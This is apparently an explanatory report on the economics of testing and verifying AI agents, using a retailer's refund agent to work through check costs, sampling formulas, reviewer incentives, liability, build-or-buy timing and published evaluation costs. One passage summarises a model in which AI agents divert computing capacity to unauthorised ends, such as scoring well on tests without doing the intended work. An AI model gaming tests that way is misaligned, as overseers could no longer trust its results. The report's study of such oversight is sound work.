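An agent faces a similar choice during a run before acting on information that may be out of date. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that saved a shipping address sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably send printed documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable.

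Suppose the refund agent is about to send a replacement to a saved address that has a 10% chance of being wrong. Checking the address costs $0.50 and gives the right answer 90% of the time. Handing the case to a person costs $10. If a parcel sent to the wrong address costs θ dollars, the expected costs are

going ahead: 0.10 × θ

checking first: 0.50 + 0.01 × θ + 0.18 × 10

handing over: 10

The second line adds the price of the check to the expected costs of confirming a wrong address (a 1% chance) and of reporting a problem, which makes the agent hand the case over (an 18% chance). Going ahead without checking is cheapest if a mistake costs less than about $26. Checking is cheapest between $26 and $770, and above $770 the agent should hand the case over without checking.

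The check isn't worth running when a mistake would cost more than the upper limit, because it misses some wrong addresses. After it confirms an address, there is still a 1.2% chance that the address is wrong. If a mistake cost $20,000, as much as a severe failure, going ahead would carry an expected loss of $244, compared with $10 for handing the case over. The agent would hand the case over whatever the result, so the $0.50 spent on the check would be wasted. There would be no upper limit for a perfect check that cost less than $9. A second check of the same quality would raise the limit to about $6,400, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's.

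Wang and colleagues also warn against scoring checks by how much they reduce the expected loss from the action already planned, because that reduction is always zero on average. In the example, the chance of a wrong address falls to 1.2% in 82% of cases and rises to 50% in the other 18%, which averages to the original 10%. An agent that used this score would never check anything. The benefit comes from switching to a different action when the check reports a problem.

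The researchers built the method into a gate between an agent and its tools and tested it on 640 simulated cases, three times each. Without any checks, two-thirds of the cases they could assess ended in a harmful action. The gate blocked all harmful actions, as did a simpler version that didn't adapt its checks to earlier results, but the gate spent 34% less on checking than the simpler version. Because the gate was cautious, an approved action went ahead in only 44% of cases.

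Both versions took the size of the possible loss into account, so the saving doesn't show how much that factor matters. Another experiment varied only the size of the loss. The gate checked none of the low-loss cases, 16% of the medium-loss cases and 63% of the high-loss cases, and took no harmful action in the high-loss cases. When it ignored the size of the loss, it acted harmfully in 64% of the high-loss cases. Results were weaker in a second simulated environment. The gate spent 21% less on checks than the simpler version, but about 8% of cases still ended in harm, and the agent completed 28.0% of its tasks compared with 30.5%. The method also needs a figure for each possible loss, which a simulator can provide but the retailer would have to estimate.

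### A fixed number of checks as output grows

A checking budget that was adequate for a small trial may not be adequate at full volume. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, studied AI-written documents of which a reviewer can check only a few claims, but their formula also fits batches of refunds. Suppose a person checks b refunds at random from a batch of n, and approves the batch if all of them are right. If a share p of batches contain no errors and the rest contain f errors each, the chance that an approved batch is free of errors is

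p / [p + (1 − p) × q], where q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

Here q is the probability that the check misses every error in a bad batch. Suppose half the batches are bad, with two errors each, and the person always checks five refunds. In a batch of ten, the check misses both errors 22% of the time, and an approved batch has an 82% chance of being free of errors. In a batch of 80, the check misses both errors 88% of the time and that chance falls to 53%, barely better than the 50% before the check. To keep that chance at 80% or more, the person would have to check 40 of the 80 refunds, which would cost $400 instead of $50.

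Bańka and Chudziak use the same threshold, L / (V + L), to decide whether to accept a result. If approving a bad batch loses three times as much (L) as approving a good one earns (V), the threshold is again 75%. Five checks are then enough for a batch of 12 but not for a batch of 13.

This decline depends on the number of errors staying the same while the batch grows. If one refund in five were wrong in every bad batch, the chance would fall only from 82% to 76%. The retailer's ordinary mistakes probably grow with its volume, so a random sample of fixed size is still useful for estimating how common they are. Severe failures are more like the two hidden errors, because there may be only one among thousands of conversations.

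The formula also assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake and that every error matters equally. Bańka and Chudziak's experiments on two fact-checking datasets matched it closely, but the experiments used the datasets' labels as a perfect reviewer's judgments, so the match mainly confirms the arithmetic. If the reviewer overlooked some errors, an approval would be even less informative.

### Whether checking stays expensive

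*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) predicts that this problem will spread through the whole economy. The paper argues that computing power and accumulated knowledge keep making agents cheaper to use, while the cost of checking their work can fall only so far because checking takes human time. More and more work therefore becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Firms will be tempted to deploy agents unchecked, because they keep the gains while others bear much of the risk.

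The retailer's costs show how this could happen. A human check now costs the same as 20 sandbox runs. If the price of a run fell from $0.50 to $0.05 and wages stayed the same, a check would cost the same as 200 runs.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that checking needs people. A program can compare the refund agent's payments with the order database for almost nothing, and a rule in the payment tool applies to every payment. AI checkers are also improving fast, as Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found with research papers. The argument is more convincing for questions that can't be answered from records, such as whether an exception to the policy was fair, and for harms that take months to appear.

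Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the checker and the agent share blind spots. The LLM judges in *GAUGE* tended to make the same mistakes, but the leading judges in RuVerBench shared far fewer, so a firm should measure the overlap for its own checkers instead of assuming it is large.

They also predict that automating junior work will reduce the future supply of reviewers, who used to learn by doing that work. If the agent handles every simple refund, new employees will get little practice before they have to judge the difficult ones. This is a forecast, but a retailer that relies on human review could cheaply guard against a shortage by leaving some ordinary requests to trainees.

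### When reviewers stop checking

Paying for human review doesn't guarantee that people will do it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system and check the result, or give it to the system without checking. The employee weighs success and failure against effort. The employer cares more about success and less about the employee's effort, and sees only the outcome.

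In the paper's illustrative figures, the employee succeeds in 75% of tasks and the AI in 65%. The employee gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12 and bears 30% of the cost of effort. For an employee who can't spot the AI's errors at all, working by hand is worth 4.5 minus the cost of effort and unchecked delegation is worth 3.1, so the employee delegates when effort costs more than 1.4. The employer gets 7.11 when effort costs 1.3 but only 4.9 when it costs 1.5, because the employee then hands everything to the AI.

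A better AI can make the employer worse off. When the AI succeeds in 65% of tasks, an employee with an effort cost of 1.0 works by hand, and the employer gets a value of 7.2. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, delegating becomes more attractive to the employee, and the employer's value falls to 6.2. Employees who are good at spotting errors are more likely to delegate and check, and employers gain from giving them AI.

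The switch is sudden because Huang and colleagues assume that the benefit of delegating is proportional to how much the employee delegates, which makes delegating everything or nothing the best choice. When they add a cost that rises faster than the amount delegated, the switch becomes gradual, but some employees still delegate too much. Huang and colleagues also assume that employees know how accurate the AI is. Employees who overestimate its accuracy check even less.

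Huang and colleagues show how to estimate the model's quantities from data on clinicians reading chest X-rays. They don't present this as a test of the theory. With the AI's help, one clinician spent about a third less time on each case and matched the expert labels on 15 of 38 cases, compared with 17 when working alone. This fits the theory, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

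The retailer's risk is that reviewers will approve refunds without reading them once the agent seems good enough. Its calculation for a small release assumed that reviewers would catch 90% of severe failures. It can test that assumption by planting faults in the conversations they review, and can base their pay or promotion partly on finding those faults. In the model, rewarding visible checking leads more people to check and reduces the harm from unchecked delegation.

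### Who bears the loss

So far, the release example has included the whole $150,000 loss from a faulty version. Suppose customers bear $100,000 of it, because the fault exposes their addresses to strangers, and the retailer bears only $50,000. At a 20% chance of a fault, the test is worth $20,000 to the retailer and its customers together, but only $4,000 to the retailer. At 5%, it is worth $1,250 to them together but nothing to the retailer, because the retailer would release the version even after an alarm.

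Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend liability rules that make firms pay for the rare, large losses they cause. If the retailer had to compensate its customers in full, the test would be worth $20,000 to it as well.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) finds that firms do not necessarily buy too little verification. In its model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as scoring well on a test without doing the intended work. Firms can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, to make diversion less rewarding. Diversion can also raise the probability of a common loss, a disaster that destroys part of every firm's output.

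When one firm verifies more, its agents do more useful work and it wants to hire more people. If all firms verify more, they compete for the same fixed number of workers, wages rise, and each firm gains less than it expected. Without the common loss, firms would therefore spend slightly too much on verification, and a small coordinated cut would make people better off. But the common loss means that one firm's verification also protects other firms, and this benefit may or may not outweigh the effect on wages.

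Pinter gets a clearer answer by starting from the same position and moving a little money from AI capacity to verification. At first, better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful output stays about the same, but agents divert less. Once this lowers the risk of a common loss, people are better off.

These results describe small changes made by all firms together, starting from the amount of verification that is best for each firm. They give the retailer no reason to test less, because its budget is too small to affect wages, and a firm that has never calculated what its tests are worth may be far from the best amount. The results weaken the case for subsidising all verification, but the case for public action is stronger where many firms depend on the same model or payment system, because one fault there could harm all of them.

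### What expected values leave out

The retailer rarely knows the chance that a version is faulty. If four of its last 20 versions were faulty, the 95% interval for that chance runs from about 8% to 42%. The test is worth at least $5,000 throughout that range, so the retailer can buy it for $1,000 without knowing the exact chance. At $15,000, the test is worth buying only if the chance is between 16% and 40%, so the retailer would have to examine its records more closely before deciding.

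This range also depends on the detection rate. If the test catches only 46% of faults, it is worth nothing when the chance of a fault is above about 36%, because even a clean result would not justify a release. The retailer should therefore vary both figures together before it buys an expensive test.

There may be no records for events that have never happened. Pinter asked four LLMs for plausible values for the model and got twelve sets of answers. Their central estimates imply a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss in a year, but two of their adverse scenarios imply 68% and 83%. The LLMs probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement on the central estimates is weak evidence. An average over such a wide range would mostly reflect how much weight someone chose to give the worst scenarios.

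Releases that are profitable on average can also bankrupt a company. Suppose each release earns $50,000 but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a data breach that costs $20 million. The expected gain is about $30,000 per release. But if the retailer has only $5 million in reserve and releases a version every two weeks, it has a 2.6% chance of going bankrupt within a year and a 23% chance within ten years. Bankruptcy also weakens the effect of liability. The retailer can't pay more than its $5 million, so it counts only a quarter of the damage when deciding whether to release, and others bear the rest.

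One remedy is a limit that no expected gain can override. Wang and colleagues' gate does this by blocking any action whose chance of causing a serious loss is above a set level, even if its average cost is low. The retailer could do the same for releases that might bankrupt it. Since it can't afford enough runs to show that such a disaster is rare enough, it should also limit the damage. If the lookup tool opened at most 100 customer records an hour and someone stopped the agent within an hour, the disclosures would cost at most $2 million.

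### Legal minimums

The law may require a test even if the retailer calculates that its value is zero. *Article 9* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires testing of AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk before they go on the market or into use. The tests must use metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are defined in advance and suited to the system's purpose. The article doesn't prescribe a number of runs or an acceptable failure rate.

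These duties don't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act to postpone them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since August 2026, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the delay for a general pause.

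The refund agent is probably not high-risk. The high-risk examples in the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, include software for sorting job applications and for scoring people for credit, but not for customer service. The interviewing agent that Zhang and Esposito studied would probably count if a firm used it to select applicants in the EU. The refund agent might count too if the retailer also used it to decide which customers may pay in instalments.

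A firm with a high-risk agent must spend at least enough to meet the legal requirements, and the value of information shows whether to spend more. The cost of meeting those requirements is still hard to estimate. According to the European Parliament's timeline, only one of the technical standards meant to help companies comply had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management. A firm that expects to come under these rules can already calculate failure limits from its volume and costs, as the retailer did, and keep a dated record showing that it set them before testing.

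## Deciding when to build, buy or wait

A testing tool can be worth more than it costs and still not be worth building yet. Agents change quickly, and a tool designed around this year's models may be useless next year, after the retailer has paid for it. If the retailer waits, it will know more about the agent it has to test, but in the meantime it must release new versions of the agent without the tool.

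The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck study such choices in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Firms can't undo most investments, so the chance to wait for better information has a value, called the *option value*. A firm that invests today gives up that option, so the investment has to earn enough to make up for it.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a tool costs $300,000 to build and saves the retailer B dollars a year. After one year there is an even chance that it is obsolete. Otherwise it saves B a year for three more years. Leaving out interest, the expected gains are

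building now: B + ½ × 3B − 300,000 = 2.5B − 300,000

waiting a year: ½ × (3B − 300,000) = 1.5B − 150,000

The second line is halved because the retailer builds only if the tool is still worth building after a year. The difference between the two is B − 150,000. By waiting, the retailer loses the first year's savings but avoids a 50% chance of wasting $300,000.

| Yearly saving (B) | Build now | Wait a year | Better choice |
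|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | −$75,000 | $0 | Never build |
| $130,000 | $25,000 | $45,000 | Wait |
| $150,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 | Either |
| $400,000 | $700,000 | $450,000 | Build now |

At $130,000, an ordinary cost-benefit calculation would approve the tool, since it gains $25,000 on average. Waiting gains $20,000 more.

The retailer's test was worth $20,000 per release when a new version had a 20% chance of a fault. With 20 releases a year, it saves $400,000, so the retailer should build it now. Even if the test finds only 46% of faults, it saves $196,000 a year and is still worth building now. With seven releases a year, the saving falls to $140,000 and waiting is slightly better. The recruitment firm, which updated its interviewing agent three times in five months, releases at roughly that pace. If only 5% of versions are faulty, the test saves $25,000 a year with 20 releases and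 is never worth building.

### Starting with a pilot

The retailer can also start small. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a company that can deploy an AI system now, run a limited pilot, or wait to see how good the next AI models are. In each period the system earns A × k × m, where A is the importance of the job, k is the company's skill at using AI and m is the quality of the AI it can get. The three choices are worth

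deploying now: A k m₀ − I + δ A (k + d) [m₀ + ρ(μ − m₀)]

piloting: −p + δ E[max(0, A (k + ℓ) M − I)]

waiting: δ E[max(0, A k M − I)]

Here m₀ is today's quality, M is the still unknown later quality, and μ is the average of M. Deployment costs I and a pilot costs p. The company's skill grows by d if it deploys and by ℓ if it runs a pilot, and δ discounts later money. An installed system captures a share ρ of any later improvement in AI. That share is high if the design is *modular*, meaning the company can replace the model without rebuilding everything around it.

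The max(0, …) in the last two lines means the company can choose not to deploy if the later AI is disappointing. More uncertainty about M raises the value of piloting and waiting, because the company keeps the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. It doesn't change the value of deploying now, which depends only on the average of M.

A pilot is better than waiting only if the skill it builds raises the expected value of the later decision by more than the pilot costs. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a pilot, because waiting keeps the same option open for free. The table applies the formulas to Tewari's example figures.

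| Average later quality (today's is 1) | Wait | Pilot | Deploy, capturing 20% of progress | Deploy, capturing 80% | Share needed for deployment to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.000 | −0.103 | −0.174 | 0.054 | 66% |
| 1.8 | 0.014 | 0.117 | −0.098 | 0.358 | 48% |
| 2.4 | 0.160 | 0.726 | 0.016 | 0.814 | 73% |

The last column falls and then rises. Moderate progress favours a modular system that can incorporate new advances. Rapid progress favours the pilot even more, because the company can later use the skill it has gained to build a better system.

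The paper is pure theory, and Tewari chose the figures to illustrate the model, not to match any real company. The model treats modular design as free and assumes the company knows in advance how much it will learn from a pilot. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, a firm that invests in AI, and discloses that the paper's themes could affect the firm's investments.

Tewari's model is about adopting AI, and only part of it applies to testing tools. As in the model, the retailer can't recover the money it spends on building a tool, and a pilot gives it skills it can use later. However, better AI always makes the system in the model more valuable, while a better refund agent may need less testing. The retailer's test was worth nothing when only 2% of new versions were faulty. On the other hand, a small set of tests can catch a real fault in the first week of use, while Tewari's pilot earns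 nothing as it runs.

Suppose the retailer spends $20,000 on a pilot, and the lessons from it cut the cost of the full tool from $300,000 to $240,000. The expected gain is then ½ × (3B − 240,000) − 20,000, or 1.5B − 140,000. At B = $130,000 this is $55,000, compared with $45,000 for waiting and $25,000 for building now. Since the pilot saves $60,000 only if the retailer builds the tool, which has a 50% chance of happening, the pilot would be worth up to $30,000.

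Anthropic's engineers recommend starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures. Most of the retailer's pilot budget would pay for staff time, since having a person check 50 cases would cost $500 and running each case five times would cost $125. Fifty independent runs per version have an 80% chance of catching a fall in the success rate from 90% to 68%, but little chance of catching a three-point fall. The engineers argue that small sets are enough early on, when each change to an agent tends to have a large effect. They also warn that tests get harder to write the longer a team waits, because the team has to work out the requirements from a live system. Their advice is based on experience with their own products and customers, not on a controlled comparison.

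Tewari adds that a pilot needs a rule for ending it, or it becomes a permanent expense. The retailer could decide beforehand to build the full tool if, after a year, the design still suits its agent and the expected saving is above $80,000 a year. At $80,000 a year, three years of savings would cover the remaining $240,000.

### Parts that last and parts that expire

How much the retailer loses when its agent changes depends on what it bought. A record of past incidents, the written requirements and the simulated order database are still useful with a new model because they don't depend on how a particular model behaves.

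Companies that train agents buy simulated environments once and reuse them for later models, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, which says that copies of websites often cost about $20,000 each. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments within a year. Test environments can also be reused for later models.

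Parts that last can gain value when models change quickly. Anthropic's engineers say that a team with a set of tests can adopt a new model in days instead of spending weeks on testing.

An LLM judge expires much sooner. A new agent can change the judge's error rates, as Li found, and the provider may retire the model the judge runs on. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice before the company retires a generally available model, but preview models may get only two weeks. OpenAI plans to withdraw the August 2025 version of GPT-5 mini, which Li used as a judge, on 11 December 2026. Each replacement would cost the retailer about $2,000 for 200 newly labelled runs. Thresholds also expire when the volume of requests changes, but the formula for calculating them stays the same.

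Public benchmarks become less useful when the best models all score about the same, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls *saturation*. Of the 60 text-based benchmarks it examines, 29 were highly or very highly saturated, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* names age as a strong predictor of saturation and finds that keeping the test questions private does little to prevent it. But the survey reports that 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. A benchmark's age is therefore a poor guide to whether it is still useful.

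Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model this as depreciation. The power of one test item to distinguish between models is

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the capability of the best models and z, from 0 to 1, measures how far developers or models already know the item. The function φ is highest when θ equals c, so items that are much too easy or much too hard reveal little. As models improve, the benchmark needs harder items, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing them rises faster and faster because few experts can do it.

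That may be true at the frontier of mathematics, but it isn't true of refund rules. A refund test that every version passes no longer helps to choose between agents, but a later failure would still reveal a regression. Anthropic's engineers keep such tests and run them continuously to catch regressions.

The mix of parts also affects the timing. If the retailer could reuse $200,000 of the work after the tool became obsolete, building now would gain 2.5B − 200,000, and would be the better choice once B reached about $80,000 a year, instead of $150,000. This puts a dollar value on Tewari's case for modular design, because the retailer should be willing to pay up to $100,000 extra for a design that makes the reuse possible. Such a design would keep the judge's prompt, the model's name and the thresholds in a settings file, separate from the cases and the order database.

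### Building, adopting or buying

The retailer can write its own tool, adopt an open-source one such as Petri, or pay for a commercial service.

| | In-house | Open-source | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High at the start, then upkeep | No licence fee, but staff time to set up and maintain | A regular fee and little set-up |
| Fit | Can match the retailer's own tools and policy | Good if staff can adapt the code | Good for common needs, weaker for unusual ones |
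| Independence | No outside owner, but the tool may share its developers' blind spots | Anyone can inspect the code, though one company may control the project | Depends on the owner, which may also sell models |
| Lock-in | To the employees who understand it | Low if the cases are in plain files | High if the supplier holds the cases and results |

Unlike an in-house tool, a subscription can be cancelled. Suppose a bought tool saves as much as the in-house one and costs $100,000 a year. Four years would cost $400,000, a third more than building, but if the tool becomes obsolete after one year, the retailer pays only $100,000. The expected gain is therefore 2.5B − 250,000, which is $50,000 more than from building. At B = $130,000, the expected gain is $75,000, which is also more than from waiting.

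An in-house tool that fits better can easily reverse this. At B = $400,000, saving 5% more a year would make up the $50,000. According to Anthropic's engineers, Bolt, whose agent builds apps, started creating its own testing system when the agent was already in wide use, and took three months.

A supplier can also cancel a service. Humanloop (2025), a commercial platform for developing and evaluating AI applications, announced on 13 August 2025 that it was joining Anthropic and would close on 8 September. Customers had 26 days to export their data before permanently losing access to it.

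OpenAI gave more notice when it withdrew its hosted Evals platform, announcing on 3 June 2026 that existing tests would become read-only on 31 October and the service would close on 30 November. *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo* (2026), its guide, describes how to recreate each test by hand in Promptfoo, an open-source tool. It warns that similarity scores may differ between the two systems and that users should validate any recreated LLM judge before relying on it to detect regressions. For that validation, the retailer would have to pay for new human labels even if its agent had not changed. At B = $130,000, an expected moving cost of $30,000 would cancel out the subscription's advantage over waiting.

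Promptfoo is no longer a neutral choice either. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying the company, and said more than a quarter of Fortune 500 firms trusted Promptfoo's tools. Promptfoo promises to keep maintaining the open-source version. Petri, by contrast, moved from Anthropic to a nonprofit. An AI developer that owns a testing tool has little power over a copy that runs on the retailer's own computers. But it decides which features and fixes come next, and it has an interest in how its models compare with its rivals'.

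Anthropic's engineers advise choosing a suitable framework quickly and putting the effort into the test cases, because a framework is only as useful as the cases it runs. That is sensible as long as the retailer keeps its own copy of the cases, human labels and results in a format other tools can read. The retailer should also try moving a few tests to another tool before it depends on the first.

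### What evaluations cost in practice

So far the retailer has paid $0.50 for each sandbox run. Published costs vary widely. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks, or about $1.84 per run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 to test one agent on eight benchmarks.

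Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects costs for many benchmarks, including PaperBench, in which agents try to replicate research papers, and the airline tasks from *τ-bench*. Two later benchmarks give costs for newer models. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) tests agents on websites, and *Video2World* (2026) tests coding agents on building interactive simulations from videos.

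| Evaluation | Reported cost | Average per task attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Airline tasks, in Hugging Face's list | $0.31 to $180 for 50 tasks | $0.01 to $3.60 |
| *WebArena-Pro* | $166 to about $800 for 300 tasks | $0.55 to $2.67 |
| Nine benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues | About $40,000 for 21,730 runs | $1.84 |
| *Video2World* | About $9,700 for nine agents on 222 tasks | $4.85 |
| PaperBench, in Hugging Face's list | About $9,500 for 20 papers | $475 |

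The retailer's $0.50 is within the range for airline tasks, which are the most similar to its own work. Judging is much cheaper, and in *WebArena-Pro* an LLM judge cost less than $4 for 300 tasks.

These figures mostly exclude staff time, and many cover a single attempt at each task. Hugging Face estimates that eight attempts would raise the $40,000 to about $320,000, and warns that such prices could leave reliable testing to the companies that build the models. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that during development, one pass over a set of coding tasks costs from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200, and a team may need dozens of passes.

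Running fewer tasks makes testing agents cheaper, but it saves less than it does for simple question-and-answer tests. Hugging Face reports that developers can cut the cost of question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models correctly, compared with a factor of 2 to 3.5 for agent tests. Asgari and colleagues made a larger cut in one case, reducing the cost of testing a DeepSeek model from $114 to $20 with an error of 0.8 percentage points, but they were estimating one agent's success rate rather than ranking many agents.

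For the retailer, the price of a run hardly affects whether to build the tool. Testing 20 releases with 200 runs each costs $2,000 a year at $0.50 a run. At $14 a run, the price for the most expensive models in *Video2World*, it would cost $56,000, far less than the $400,000 the tool saves. But the 30,000 runs needed to bound a rare failure would cost $420,000 instead of $15,000.

The retailer shouldn't rely on published prices for that decision. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the costs on a public leaderboard from the agents' token counts and found that the listed and recalculated costs differed by a factor of up to 11.7. One coding run listed at $489 came to about $42, because the leaderboard had not properly accounted for the lower price that model providers charge for repeated text. They also found that testing only tasks of medium difficulty underestimated the cost of a full set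 of coding tasks by 20%. A pilot that runs 50 typical refund requests five times each would give the retailer its own cost per run before it commits $300,000.
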